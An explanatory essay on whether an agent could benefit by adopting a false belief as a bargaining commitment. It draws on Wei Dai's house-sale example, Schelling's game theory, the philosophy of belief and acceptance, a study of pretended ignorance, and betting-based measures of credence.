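# Changing one's own beliefs as a means of commitment

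## Why an agent might want a belief it does not have

In game theory and bargaining theory, a commitment is a step that makes a future action certain or more likely, so that other people can rely on the action or must take it into account. People can commit themselves by signing a contract with a penalty clause, or by going to a market with only twenty pounds. In principle, an agent (anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program) could also commit itself by changing what it believes. If other people can tell what the agent believes and adjust their behaviour to it, the agent can sometimes benefit from a belief that its evidence does not support, and even from one that is plainly false. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can adopt a belief in order to gain such a benefit, and game theorists have tried to work out when the benefit would be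 real.

### A seller who cannot keep a secret

The computer engineer Wei Dai gives a simple example. Someone has to leave town and asks a broker to sell their house. The broker is honest and hard-working but can't keep secrets, so if the seller reveals the lowest price they would accept, buyers will find it out and offer little more. Most sellers would give the broker a higher figure. Wei Dai then supposes that the broker is the seller's own future self, and asks whether the seller would lie to that future self if the future self would believe it (perhaps with the help of memory-altering technology) and the lie would make money.

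Some readers objected that this involves no lie, because a lowest acceptable price is partly a decision and a seller who raises it has made a new one. Wei Dai therefore based the price on a fact, the mortgage balance. The bank will take the house unless it sells by a certain date, so the seller is better off selling at any price above the balance than not selling. The balance is on record, so a seller who overestimates it is mistaken.

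Suppose, to put numbers on this, that the balance is 200 (all figures are in thousands) and that the most a buyer would pay lies somewhere between 200 and 300, with every value equally likely. The buyer can read *r*, the figure the seller takes to be the balance. The buyer makes one offer of exactly *r* if the house is worth that much to the buyer, and otherwise walks away. The seller clears *r* − 200 on a sale, and a sale happens with probability (300 − *r*)/100, so the seller's expected gain is

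(*r* − 200)(300 − *r*)/100.

| Balance the seller believes in | Chance of a sale | Gain if the house sells | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (the truth) | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 225 | 75% | 25 | 18.75 |
| 250 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 275 | 25% | 75 | 18.75 |
| 300 | 0% | no sale | 0 |

A well-informed seller always sells but never gains anything. The seller gains most by mistakenly believing the figure is 250, even though half the buyers then don't buy the house. This belief cuts the buyer's average gain from 50 to 12.5 and raises the seller's from zero to 25. The other 12.5 that the buyer loses goes to nobody. It is the value of sales that would have benefited both sides but did not happen.

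The seller gains only if the buyer recognizes the seller's belief and responds to it. If a buyer who didn't know what the seller believed happened to offer 230, the mistaken seller would refuse and forgo a gain of 30. A false belief about one's own debts would normally be expected to cause this kind of loss.

The seller's mistaken belief can work as a commitment even if the buyer knows it is mistaken. A buyer who knows that the balance is 200 still has no reason to offer 210, because the seller will refuse it. An ordinary bluff, by contrast, works only if the buyer believes something false.

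The commitment fails if the buyer can produce the mortgage statement, correct the seller's belief and then offer 200. A buyer who values the house at 280 would then gain 80 instead of 30, and so would pay up to 50 for the statement. One participant in the discussion of the example argued that even without such evidence, a rational seller would realise that an earlier self had probably inflated the figure, and would lower it. If that is right, the seller has to forget the plan as well as the true balance.

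Other participants looked for ways to get the better price without the false belief. The most popular was to keep the buyer from learning the seller's true minimum, which ought to be easier when the negotiating team has one member. The buyer would then have to guess the seller's limit, as in an ordinary negotiation. Another participant proposed building the agent so that it cannot accept less than its "minimum" even though it knows the true one. The same participant added that if the agent is one's own future self, a contract with a third party could have the same effect by making any sale below the "minimum" ruinous. On the numbers above, a binding contract or a built-in rule set at 250 is worth the same 25 as the false belief, because the buyer again has to offer 250 or leave. Both are also more robust than the false belief, which the buyer could correct by showing the seller the mortgage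 statement. A seller bound by a contract or rule already knows what the statement says, so seeing it would change nothing.

So the false belief seems to be a tool for someone who has no better one. One participant would probably use it anyway if the profit were large enough and the truth about the topic did not matter much, but worried about everyone else doing the same. The bargaining advantages would then cancel out, and everyone would still be worse off for holding false beliefs. Outsiders could not easily tell who had done it, so they could not punish it as they would visible cheating.

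### Credence, evidence and the other kind of reason

The seller above either believes the balance is 250 or does not, but real belief usually comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Under the standard rule for changing credences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the Principle of Conditionalization, an agent gives zero credence to every possibility that the new evidence rules out, then scales up its remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1.

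Suppose a seller does not remember the exact mortgage balance and has a credence of 0.6 that it is 200, 0.3 that it is 225 and 0.1 that it is 250. If a letter from the bank then rules out 225, the seller's credence rises to about 0.86 for 200 and 0.14 for 250, so the seller is still six times as confident in 200 as in 250.

This good reasoning costs the seller money. Assume that the seller cares only about the average gain and would have to make up any shortfall on the mortgage. The lowest price worth accepting is then the average of the possible balances, weighted by credence. The letter lowers that price from 212.5 to about 207. A buyer who can see the change lowers the offer, and the seller's expected gain, calculated with the true balance of 200, falls from about 10.9 to about 6.6. By the same arithmetic, the seller can profit without becoming certain of a falsehood. A credence of one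 half in 250 and one half in 200 gives a minimum price of 225 and three quarters of the largest possible gain.

But the seller cannot acquire this belief by updating on evidence. Learning that it would be lucrative to believe the balance is 250 does not rule out a balance of 200. The profit is a practical reason for the belief, meaning a consideration that shows the belief would be useful or good to hold (many philosophers write "pragmatic" instead). Philosophers distinguish this from an evidential reason, which bears on whether a proposition is true.

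True beliefs usually serve people best because, as Reisner (2016) points out in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, people use their beliefs to avoid things like walking into walls and burning the toast. But a false belief can be more useful in outlandish cases, such as a demon who punishes people for believing the truth, and in everyday ones, such as a task at which an overconfident person does better. Evidentialists hold that even then only the evidence counts as a reason to believe, which Reisner describes as the default position in the debate. Pragmatists disagree, and some go much further. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, defends the view that being evidence for a claim is never enough to make a consideration a reason to believe that claim.

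An evidentialist can grant that the house seller would be richer for believing in 250 and has good reason to wish for that belief. The evidentialist denies only that the money counts in favour of the proposition or makes believing it reasonable. The dispute therefore matters more for judging a seller who acquires the belief than for deciding whether a seller would want to acquire it.

### How having fewer options can help

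Economists had studied the strategic problem in the house sale long before Wei Dai's example, mostly without involving false beliefs. The usual illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. In the table, A's payoff comes first. The numbers are arbitrary except for their ranking.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
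| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given action of the other player. A's best reply is to go straight if B swerves and to swerve if B goes straight. When A is unsure what B will do, the better choice depends on A's credence *p* that B will go straight. A's expected payoff is 1 − 11*p* from going straight and −*p* from swerving, so A should go straight only if *p* is below one tenth.

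A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that theorists care about equilibria because if everybody believed a prediction that was not one, at least one player would do better by departing from it. Chicken has an equilibrium in which only A swerves and another in which only B does. (It also has one in which each driver goes straight with probability one tenth.) Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which only the other swerves, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs.

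Suppose now that A, in full view of B, pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. A can no longer swerve, so B's best reply is to swerve, and A wins because A has fewer options than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that an extra option never makes an agent worse off if nobody else responds to its choice, because the agent can ignore the option. When other people respond to what the agent might do, an extra option can leave it worse off.

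The house seller is in this position. "Refuse anything under 250" and "offer 250, or leave" are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium even when the seller knows that the balance is 200. But if the buyer offered 210 anyway, a well-informed seller would accept it rather than lose the house, and a buyer who foresees this will never offer 250. Game theorists handle such cases by requiring a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which the players' strategies are best replies to each other in every part of the game, including parts that play never reaches. The well-informed seller's refusal fails that test, whereas a seller who sincerely believes the balance is 250 would refuse 210.

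The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of manoeuvre a subject of study. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled hitting on the idea in graduate school that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) also uses a house sale, but from the buyer's side. A buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Schelling advises him to make this true by placing an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, and he need only show the seller the bet.

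Schelling also describes how the seller can get around the contract. He can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. Contracts of this sort bind the buyer only to the extent that the third party is unwilling to renegotiate them.

Schelling's essay already includes cases where a belief helps someone bargain or resist a threat. He imagines a cult whose members take the words "cross my heart" to be absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, the members have an advantage in every negotiation, because "$16,000, cross my heart" is a final offer when a member says it, while an outsider's figure is still open to haggling. Elsewhere he suggests that someone who would lose by carrying out a threat could pretend to be mistaken about the loss, so that the other side expects him to blunder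 ahead. This is nearly what Wei Dai's seller does, except that Schelling's threatener only pretends to hold the belief. For a person who wants to discourage threats, Schelling writes that the best thing of all may be "genuine ignorance, obstinacy, or simple disbelief", because it may be more convincing. He adds that the other side has to see it before committing itself to the threat, since after that disbelief only makes the damage certain.

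The game of Chicken shows why a false belief can be both useful and dangerous. Schelling notes in a footnote that the right of way may go to the driver who first becomes fully and visibly insured, since that driver no longer has a reason to avoid a crash. The other driver cannot copy the move, because no company would now sell the policy. Suppose instead that A only *believes*, wrongly, that a policy covers everything, and so expects to lose 0 in a crash instead of 10. Going straight now looks better to A whatever B does, and if B can see what A believes, B will swerve, just as if the policy existed. But B can form the same false belief without needing an insurer to agree. If both drivers do so, they collide and lose 10 each.

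In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) draws the general lesson that "it may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". He thought people could often fulfil this wish to some extent, because much of their rationality depends on things outside their heads, such as hearing aids, the post and the people who act for them. A negotiator can switch off a hearing aid, but it is much less clear what the house seller should do about a remembered mortgage balance.

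An agent that knows the belief is false may not be able to give it to itself. It might try deciding to believe, follow Pascal's advice and act like a believer until belief comes, or, if it can, rewrite the part of itself that holds the belief. Even if it succeeds, the belief may not be worth having, because a contract or a settled disposition to refuse low offers might get it the same price, and the other players may be changing their beliefs too.

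## Acting as if something is true, and believing it

A house seller who owes 200 on the mortgage gets a better price by believing that the balance is 250. It would be much easier for the seller to keep believing the truth and act as if the balance were 250. Whether that would work as well depends on what believing adds to acting. Philosophers have described several attitudes that people can mistake for belief because they lead to some of the same behaviour.

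People sometimes act as if something is true without believing it. A lawyer who thinks her client is guilty argues in court that he is innocent. A tourist freezes on a glass floor high above the ground, despite knowing that it will hold. A poker player with a weak hand bets as if it were strong. A man goes to church every Sunday and recites the creed, although he is not convinced that it is true.

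### Belief and four attitudes that resemble it

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Beliefs form and change more or less automatically as evidence comes in, according to Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, and people rely on them by default when they reason and plan. Beliefs also stay the same from one setting to the next. It would be very odd, Soter notes, to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. (Some philosophers identify believing something with having a credence in it above some threshold. Weatherson (2016), in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, rejects this, partly because a person's credences in two propositions can each be above the threshold while the credence that both are true falls below it.)

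Acceptance is more like a decision than belief is. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, L. Jonathan Cohen says that someone who believes *p* is disposed to feel that *p* is true when the matter comes up. Someone who accepts *p* has "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that *p*", which means using *p* as a premise in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. Cohen asks which of the two a jury's verdict should express. A juror may be unable to stop believing a confession that the judge has ruled inadmissible, but can still leave it out of the reasoning behind the verdict.

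The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant. In Soter's version of the lawyer example, the lawyer accepts her client's innocence in the courtroom but not at brunch with friends. People can also believe something without accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes Bratman's example of someone who believes a ladder is stable but won't take that for granted until they have checked, because so much depends on it. The same entry reports Bas van Fraassen's view that scientists often accept a theory as an adequate basis for research without thinking it literally true.

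These writers do not all use "accept" in quite the same way. In Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, accepting *p* includes regarding it as true, which is more than adopting it as a working assumption. By that standard the lawyer only assumes her client's innocence for the length of the trial, though she accepts it in the broader sense that Soter finds in most of the literature.

Pretence means behaving as a believer would while knowing that one does not believe. The poker player does this when she bluffs, and her reasoning shows how pretence differs from acceptance. Suppose the pot holds 100 and she bets another 100. With the best hand, she would win 100 if her opponent folded and 200 if he called, so she would hope for a call. With a hand that is sure to lose a showdown, she wins 100 if he folds and loses 100 if he calls, so the bet is profitable only if he folds more than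 half the time. She therefore uses the true premise that her hand is weak to decide whether to bluff. She uses "I have the best hand" only to work out what a player with that hand would do, so that she can copy it. If her opponent then raises heavily, she folds, whereas a player who believed she had the best hand would call.

The churchgoer could be pretending too, if he goes only to keep the peace with his parents. But Alston thinks many committed Christians accept the doctrines without firmly believing them, and he denies that they are pretending. They can pray as faithfully as believers and use the doctrines to think about work, other people and social questions. A pretender might look the same in church, but he doesn't use the doctrines when he makes decisions alone.

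The tourist's case is different, because nobody chooses to freeze on a glass floor. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this sort of reaction an alief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) explains an alief as an innate or habitual response to a stimulus, such as hesitating on a glass floor at the top of a tall building despite knowing that it is safe. The Christian Science Monitor's *At Grand Canyon skywalk, controversial twist on eco-tourism* reports that most visitors seemed tentative as they reached the glass and many admitted to vertigo in their first steps, but some were soon jumping up and down. They presumably believed that the floor would hold, since they had paid to walk on it. Other philosophers, including Eric Schwitzgebel, have criticised Gendler's account. But whatever the reaction is called, a person can have it without the matching belief,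 so a house seller who trained himself to wince at any offer below 250 might still accept 210.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the phrase "belief in belief" for the conviction that it is good or proper to believe something. According to Yudkowsky's *Belief in Belief* (2007), Dennett observed that when a thing is hard to believe, it is often much easier to believe that one ought to believe it. Yudkowsky adds that people in this position can rarely admit it to themselves, because they think believing is virtuous and would have to admit that they don't believe. The house seller starts with a mercenary form of belief in belief ("I'd be richer if I thought the balance was 250"). He has no trouble admitting this to himself, but admitting it brings him no closer to the belief.

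The next table applies all five attitudes to the four people. Some of the answers depend on details that the cases leave open.

| | Lawyer: "My client is innocent" | Tourist: "I am about to fall" | Poker player: "I have the best hand" | Churchgoer: "The creed is true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | No | No | No | No, or only weakly |
| Acceptance | Yes, in court | No, since the tourist plans the walk on the premise that the floor is safe | No, since she plans her bets on the premise that the hand is weak | Yes, if he lives by it |
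| Pretence | Only if she feigns personal conviction | No, the fear is real | Yes | Yes, if he goes only for show |
| Alief | None needed | Yes | None needed | Perhaps, if the service fills him with awe |
| Belief in belief | Only if she thinks she ought to be convinced | No | Only if she thinks real confidence would serve her better | Yes, if he thinks he ought to believe |

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

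Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is simply to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. If so, the difference between believing something and acting as if it were true is smaller than it looks. Gilbert Ryle, who inspired much of this tradition, gave the example of a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells people so and draws conclusions from it, but also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns others.

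In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) argues that to believe something is to match, closely enough, the cluster of dispositions people associate with that belief. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, these include dispositions to act, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, to have certain conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised to find no beer there, and to think certain things, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and how close the match has to be depends on why one is asking whether someone holds the belief.

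Someone can believe there is beer in the fridge and not show it. Schwitzgebel imagines a stingy man, Joe, who won't offer his beer to a guest or even admit that he has any. Joe still counts as a believer because his stinginess explains his odd behaviour, and does so only in a narrow range of situations. He may be thinking about the beer the whole time, and once he no longer risks losing it to the guest, he will again behave like anyone else who believes they have some.

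Schwitzgebel also thinks that whether a person believes something sometimes has no simple answer. In his example, Geraldine sincerely denies to friends that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but becomes suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. He holds that once someone has described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

Most philosophers of mind disagree, at least about what underlies belief. They tend to be representationalists, who think a believer stores a representation of the proposition in the mind, ready for use in reasoning and planning. Dispositionalists can reply with a thought experiment from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which an alien named Rudolfo arrives on Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes tax returns are due on 15 April,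 even if nobody knows what goes on inside his head.

### Does real belief add anything?

If belief is a pattern of dispositions, the house seller may not need to worry about how to acquire one. The argument would go like this:

1. To believe *p* is to be disposed to act, infer and feel as if *p*.
2. An agent can make itself act as if *p* in every circumstance.
3. An agent that acts as if *p* in every circumstance has all the dispositions in premise 1.
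4. So an agent can come to believe *p* by making itself act as if *p*, and nothing is left for "real" belief to add.

Representationalists reject premise 1. So do Moore and Botterill (2023), who argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel's improvements to the older dispositional view fail. Functionalists who define a belief partly by its typical causes, such as perception and inference, raise another objection. On their view, a state that an agent adopted for profit, and that no evidence could change, might not be a belief, however much it made the agent behave like a believer.

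A dispositionalist can accommodate some of this by counting the tendency to revise beliefs in light of evidence as one of the relevant dispositions. But then a fixed policy of acting as if the balance were 250 imitates the belief poorly, because a mortgage statement would normally change a believer's mind but would not change the policy.

Premise 2 is the weakest, because people who accept or pretend something do so only in some circumstances. The lawyer argues from her client's innocence in court, but she would not rely on it when choosing a babysitter. Soter's account helps explain this limit. In Soter's view, a person who accepts something they do not believe is preventing an existing belief from having its usual effects on reasoning and action, through the same mechanisms that people use to regulate their responses to emotions. The original belief remains, and will guide behaviour again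 when the person stops holding it back.

A pretender depends on the true belief even more. Yudkowsky borrows a parable from Carl Sagan about someone who claims to have a dragon in the garage. When visitors ask to see it, the claimant says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, the claimant says it is inaudible. When they propose throwing flour into the air to reveal its outline, the claimant replies at once that flour passes through it. Yudkowsky points out that to know in advance which results will need excuses, the claimant must have an accurate picture of the garage somewhere in mind. Similarly, a bluffer has to remember how weak her hand is to know when to fold.

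Suppose the seller tries to remove the exceptions and acts as if the balance were 250 everywhere, including in household budgeting, in private thought, and in deciding whether to continue the policy. His reason for the policy is that the balance is really 200 and that appearing to believe otherwise raises the price. If he ever consults that reason, he is not acting as if the balance were 250 in that circumstance. If he never consults it and it never influences him, it is hard to say in what sense he still believes the balance is 200. So an agent that completely satisfied premise 2 would have stopped pretending, and the premise simply assumes that an agent can get itself into that condition.

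Premise 3 is doubtful because much of what believers do is private. A seller who only pretends to believe that the balance is 250 can tell the buyer that it is, but not sincerely. He can reason aloud from 250 while privately reasoning from 200, and when the statement arrives he has to feign surprise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the reverse case, a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. Dispositionalists like Schwitzgebel can still say that the Muscovite has this belief, because of what he says to himself and the disapproval he feels. By the same standard, the pretending seller believes that the balance is 200, not 250. Like Joe with his beer, he has an obvious motive for hiding his belief.

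Acceptance is closer to belief than pretence is. Alston lists six tendencies of someone who believes *p*: to say yes when asked whether *p*, to feel that *p* is the case, to believe what follows from it, to use it as a premise, to be surprised if it proves false, and to act appropriately. He thinks acceptance brings versions of all of these except the feeling. That seems right for his devout churchgoer but not for acceptance in general, since a lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent while thinking him guilty would hardly be surprised if he confessed.

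The dispositional view therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the argument draws. An agent that came to act, infer and feel as if *p*, without private reservations, would believe *p*, and nothing more would be required. Making oneself behave like a believer in front of other people takes much less than this.

### How well people pretend not to know something

Even a small achievement might fool a buyer. Some of the best evidence on this comes from *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (Mazor, Firestone and Phillips, 2026), which tested whether people can behave as they would if they lacked a piece of knowledge. Of the 1,001 English-speaking adults recruited online, 500 played Battleship, looking for three ships hidden on a grid of 25 squares, and 501 played Hangman, guessing a hidden word letter by letter.

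Each person played five ordinary games and five "pretend" games, in random order. In a pretend game, the solution stayed on the screen throughout, and Hangman players also had to type the word before they began. The researchers told participants to play as though they did not know the solution, and offered bonus points if their choices and timing looked like those of people who really did not know it.

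Participants did this surprisingly well. They took about 16 guesses to finish Battleship whether or not they were pretending. In Hangman they made more wrong guesses when pretending (2.8 on average, against 1.9), but they made the most on the words that genuine players found hardest (the correlation across words was 0.97). In both games, their deliberate wrong guesses were better than random ones would have been, given what they were pretending to know.

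Pretenders also reproduced patterns that few people could have described beforehand. Genuine players guessed faster when they were about to score a hit, slowed down straight after one, and took longest when their uncertainty was neither very high nor very low. Pretenders showed all three effects. If the three-square submarine is still afloat, a genuine player who has just hit both squares of a two-square boat can't tell whether those squares are part of the submarine. In this situation, genuine players checked for a third square on 52% of their next guesses. Pretenders knew there wasn't one, but still checked on 22% of theirs. Once the submarine had sunk, the figure was 4% for both groups.

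The imitation also had flaws. In Battleship, genuine players were 109 milliseconds faster on hits than on misses, and pretenders exaggerated the gap to 293 milliseconds. In both experiments, the pretenders' games were too much alike, with few very lucky or unlucky ones. Pretenders in Hangman also tended to open with the same letter whatever the word's category or length.

Pretenders did worst when they had to work out what would have come to mind if they hadn't known the answer. The researchers showed Hangman players the partly completed name of a fruit, _A_A_A, and asked for the next letter. Among genuine players, 90% chose B or N, presumably thinking of BANANA. So did 78% of the pretenders who knew that the word was BANANA, but only 29% of those who knew that it was PAPAYA. Many in the PAPAYA group seem to have realised that they should avoid P, but not that BANANA would have occurred to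 them at once. Similarly, for a body part beginning HA, knowing that the answer was HAIR made people much less likely to guess the letters of HAND.

After playing, the participants watched replays of other people's games and tried to pick out the pretenders. They were right 51% of the time in both experiments, no better than chance, even though they had just done the same pretending themselves. A simple statistical classifier was right 72% of the time in Battleship and 60% in Hangman, based on how long players took, how good their choices were, and how many irrational guesses they made.

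Mazor and colleagues conclude that people run a simplified, slightly exaggerated model of their own minds. Alternatively, participants may have managed to suppress the solution and then played normally. Doing that on demand would be closer to changing a belief than to pretending. The researchers cannot rule out this explanation but consider it unlikely, because it is hard to ignore a solution that is on the screen and because suppression would not explain why pretend games were so repetitive. Only 42 participants mentioned suppressing the information, and the main results held without them.

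These results suggest that someone pretending to believe something can fool a person who watches for a few minutes, but is less likely to fool an audience that can analyse many examples statistically or ask questions where knowing the truth affects what comes to mind. The experiments tested pretended ignorance, and keeping up a specific false belief about a mortgage might be harder.

The larger difference from the house sale is that the participants had nothing to gain by dropping the act. The researchers paid them for resembling genuine players, and extra guesses carried no penalty. A seller who is only pretending does better to drop the act once the buyer makes a final offer of 210, which a seller who really believed the figure of 250 would refuse. A buyer who cannot tell the two sellers apart by watching them can do so by making that offer.

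## What choices can show about a credence

Choices with something at stake, such as the house seller's response to a final offer, seem to reveal what people really believe. In the 1920s and 1930s, the English philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used such choices to put a number on how strongly a person believes something. If a credence is just a pattern of choices, an agent that always bets as if its credence in war were 0.8 has that credence, and it can acquire the credence by starting to bet that way.

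### The price of a bet

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the method with a *unit bet*, which pays £1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8 expects 0.8 × £1 + 0.2 × £0 = 80p from a unit bet on rain. So 80p is the most they should pay for the bet and the least they should sell it for. The betting interpretation reverses this reasoning. If a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet at 80p, their credence in rain is 0.8. Schwarz compares this to defining an object's mass by the number of standard kilograms that balance it on a pair of scales.

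The interpretation also suggests why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in one proposition, 0.2 in a second that is incompatible with it, and 0.5 that one of the two is true. They will pay 40p and 20p for £1 bets on the two propositions, and sell a £1 bet on "one or the other" for 50p. The payouts cancel, so they lose 10p whatever happens.

But people don't value bets purely by their average payout. A second million pounds matters less to most people than the first, and Ramsey noted that some people enjoy the excitement of betting while others dislike it. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences at all. The monk would not favour one bet over another, yet he could still be more confident of rain than of snow. A functionalist can answer that the monk's state counts as a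 credence because of the role such a state plays in people who do have preferences. That seems reasonable, but it gives up the idea that a person's own bets determine their credences.

### When the offer changes the belief

Another difficulty affects people with ordinary preferences. Ramsey wrote that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter" a person's opinion, much as a charge used to measure an electric field disturbs it. In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) turned this remark into a general objection.

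Sometimes the bet affects whether the proposition is true. Rabinowicz and Eriksson's shorter version of the argument, *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (2014), describes someone who is fairly confident of falling asleep tonight but might lie awake all night if there were money on it. In Schwarz's starker case, he is quite confident that he will buy no bets today, but it would be foolish to pay even 10p for a unit bet on that, since buying it would make the proposition false.

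Bets on one's own actions have no stable price. Someone who would need to be paid at least £5 to go for a run will pay £90 for a bet that returns £100 if they run, and will then run. They will refuse to pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if they run, although the odds are the same, because a profit of £1 isn't worth the effort.

In other cases the offer carries information. A stranger who offers a bet on a horse may know something about the horse. An offer can also make a person wary without changing their credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson imagine a bookmaker who asks the customer to agree to take either side of a bet, and only then says which side the customer gets.

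Rabinowicz and Eriksson conclude that the price someone will accept for a bet on a proposition reflects how likely they think the proposition would be to come true if they made the bet, given that they had the chance to make it. This equals their present credence in the proposition only when neither the offer nor the bet makes a difference. Defenders of betting can fall back on the weaker claim that bets only measure credences, as a thermometer measures temperature within a certain range. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that bets have no such safe range, since an offer can in principle carry information about any proposition. They prefer to think of a belief as an internal state that tracks the truth and guides behaviour, with betting as only one of its effects.

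### The same choices from a different credence

Even without this interference, an observer who sees every choice an agent makes may not be able to work out the agent's credences, because choices also depend on what the agent cares about. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the example of a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win an election but loathes him so much that she won't care about the money if he wins. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and anyone who takes her bets as a forecast will be misled.

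Economists call this *state-dependent utility*. A state is a way the world might turn out, and utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. If *p*(*s*) is the agent's credence in state *s*, and *u*(*s*, *x*) is the value to the agent of outcome *x* in that state, then the expected utility of an act that leads to outcome *f*(*s*) in each state is

Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*, *f*(*s*)), summed over the states.

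Credences and utilities enter this formula only as products. If we divide the credence in each state *s* by any positive number *k*(*s*) and multiply every utility in that state by the same number, each product stays the same. The new credences may not add up to 1, but we can divide them all by their total. This scales every expected utility by the same factor, so the ranking of the acts does not change. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane drew out the consequences in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). If an agent maximizes expected utility and rules out no state, its choices fit *any* set of credences that rules out no state, given suitable utilities.

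They illustrated the problem with currencies. Suppose a trader values only dollars and has a credence of one half that a treaty will pass. A euro will be worth one dollar if it passes and two dollars if it fails. The trader's fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the treaty passes is 50 cents. The fair price for a bet that pays €1 if it passes is a third of a euro, because a euro lost if the treaty fails is worth twice as much as a euro won if it passes. Someone who assumed that the trader valued euros equally in both cases would infer a credence of one third from the euro price.

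An agent could use the same arithmetic deliberately. Suppose a mayor with a credence of 0.2 in war must decide whether to build air-raid shelters. With shelters, the outcome is worth 40 to her in war and 70 in peace. Without them, it is worth 0 in war and 100 in peace. She then changes what she cares about, so that everything at stake matters four times as much to her in war and a quarter as much in peace.

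| | Expected utility of building | Expected utility of not building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.2, ordinary stakes | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 70 = 64 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80 | Don't build |
| Credence 0.8, ordinary stakes | 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20 | Build |
| Credence 0.2, altered stakes | 0.2 × 160 + 0.8 × 17.5 = 46 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 25 = 20 | Build |

The mayor with altered stakes acts exactly like someone who thinks war is four times as likely as peace. If she values money in the same lopsided way, she will also pay up to 80p for a unit bet on war, and on the betting interpretation her credence will be 0.8. Measured by her original stakes, she loses as much as she would through a false belief, because building gives her 64 when she could have had 80.

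The match holds after ordinary evidence arrives. Suppose the mayor hears a report of troop movements that is three times as likely if war is coming as if it isn't. Her odds on war rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, a credence of about 0.43. A believer who started at 0.8 and hears the same report goes from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 12 to 1, a credence of about 0.92. The mayor's altered stakes multiply her odds by 16, and 16 × 3/4 is 12, which matches the believer's odds. In general, evidence multiplies the credence in each state by the probability of that evidence in that state. The stakes multiply it separately, and the order doesn't matter.

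An observer cannot distinguish the mayor's altered stakes from a changed credence, because they multiply everything in a state by one number. Stakes altered in other ways can be detected. Baccelli discusses a Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks the two equally likely. If she dies, he will become more cautious about money, so that a sum *x* will be worth √*x* to him instead of *x*. With a prize of 100, he would rather bet that the operation succeeds *and* a one-in-five draw comes up (worth 0.1 × 100 = 10) than bet that it fails (0.5 × √100 = 5). With a prize of 9, he would rather bet that it fails (1.5 against 0.9). No single set of credences with ordinary stakes fits both choices, so an observer could tell that credences alone did not explain them.

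If she were completely certain of peace, however, her credence in war would be zero. Her stakes could then be multiplied by any amount, and the product of the two would still be zero.

### Where the match fails

The mayor and the believer agree about shelters because neither of them can affect whether war comes. Suppose each could send a peace mission that would halve the chance of war. For a believer who puts the chance of war at 0.8, with ordinary stakes and no shelters, the mission raises the chance of peace from 0.2 to 0.6. Since peace is worth 100 more than war, the mission is worth sending at any cost up to 40. For the mayor with altered stakes, it raises the chance of peace from 0.8 to 0.9, and peace is worth only 25 more than war, so the gain is 2.5. Costs also count for less with her, because they will probably fall in peacetime, but the mission would still be worth at most 4 to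 her on the original scale.

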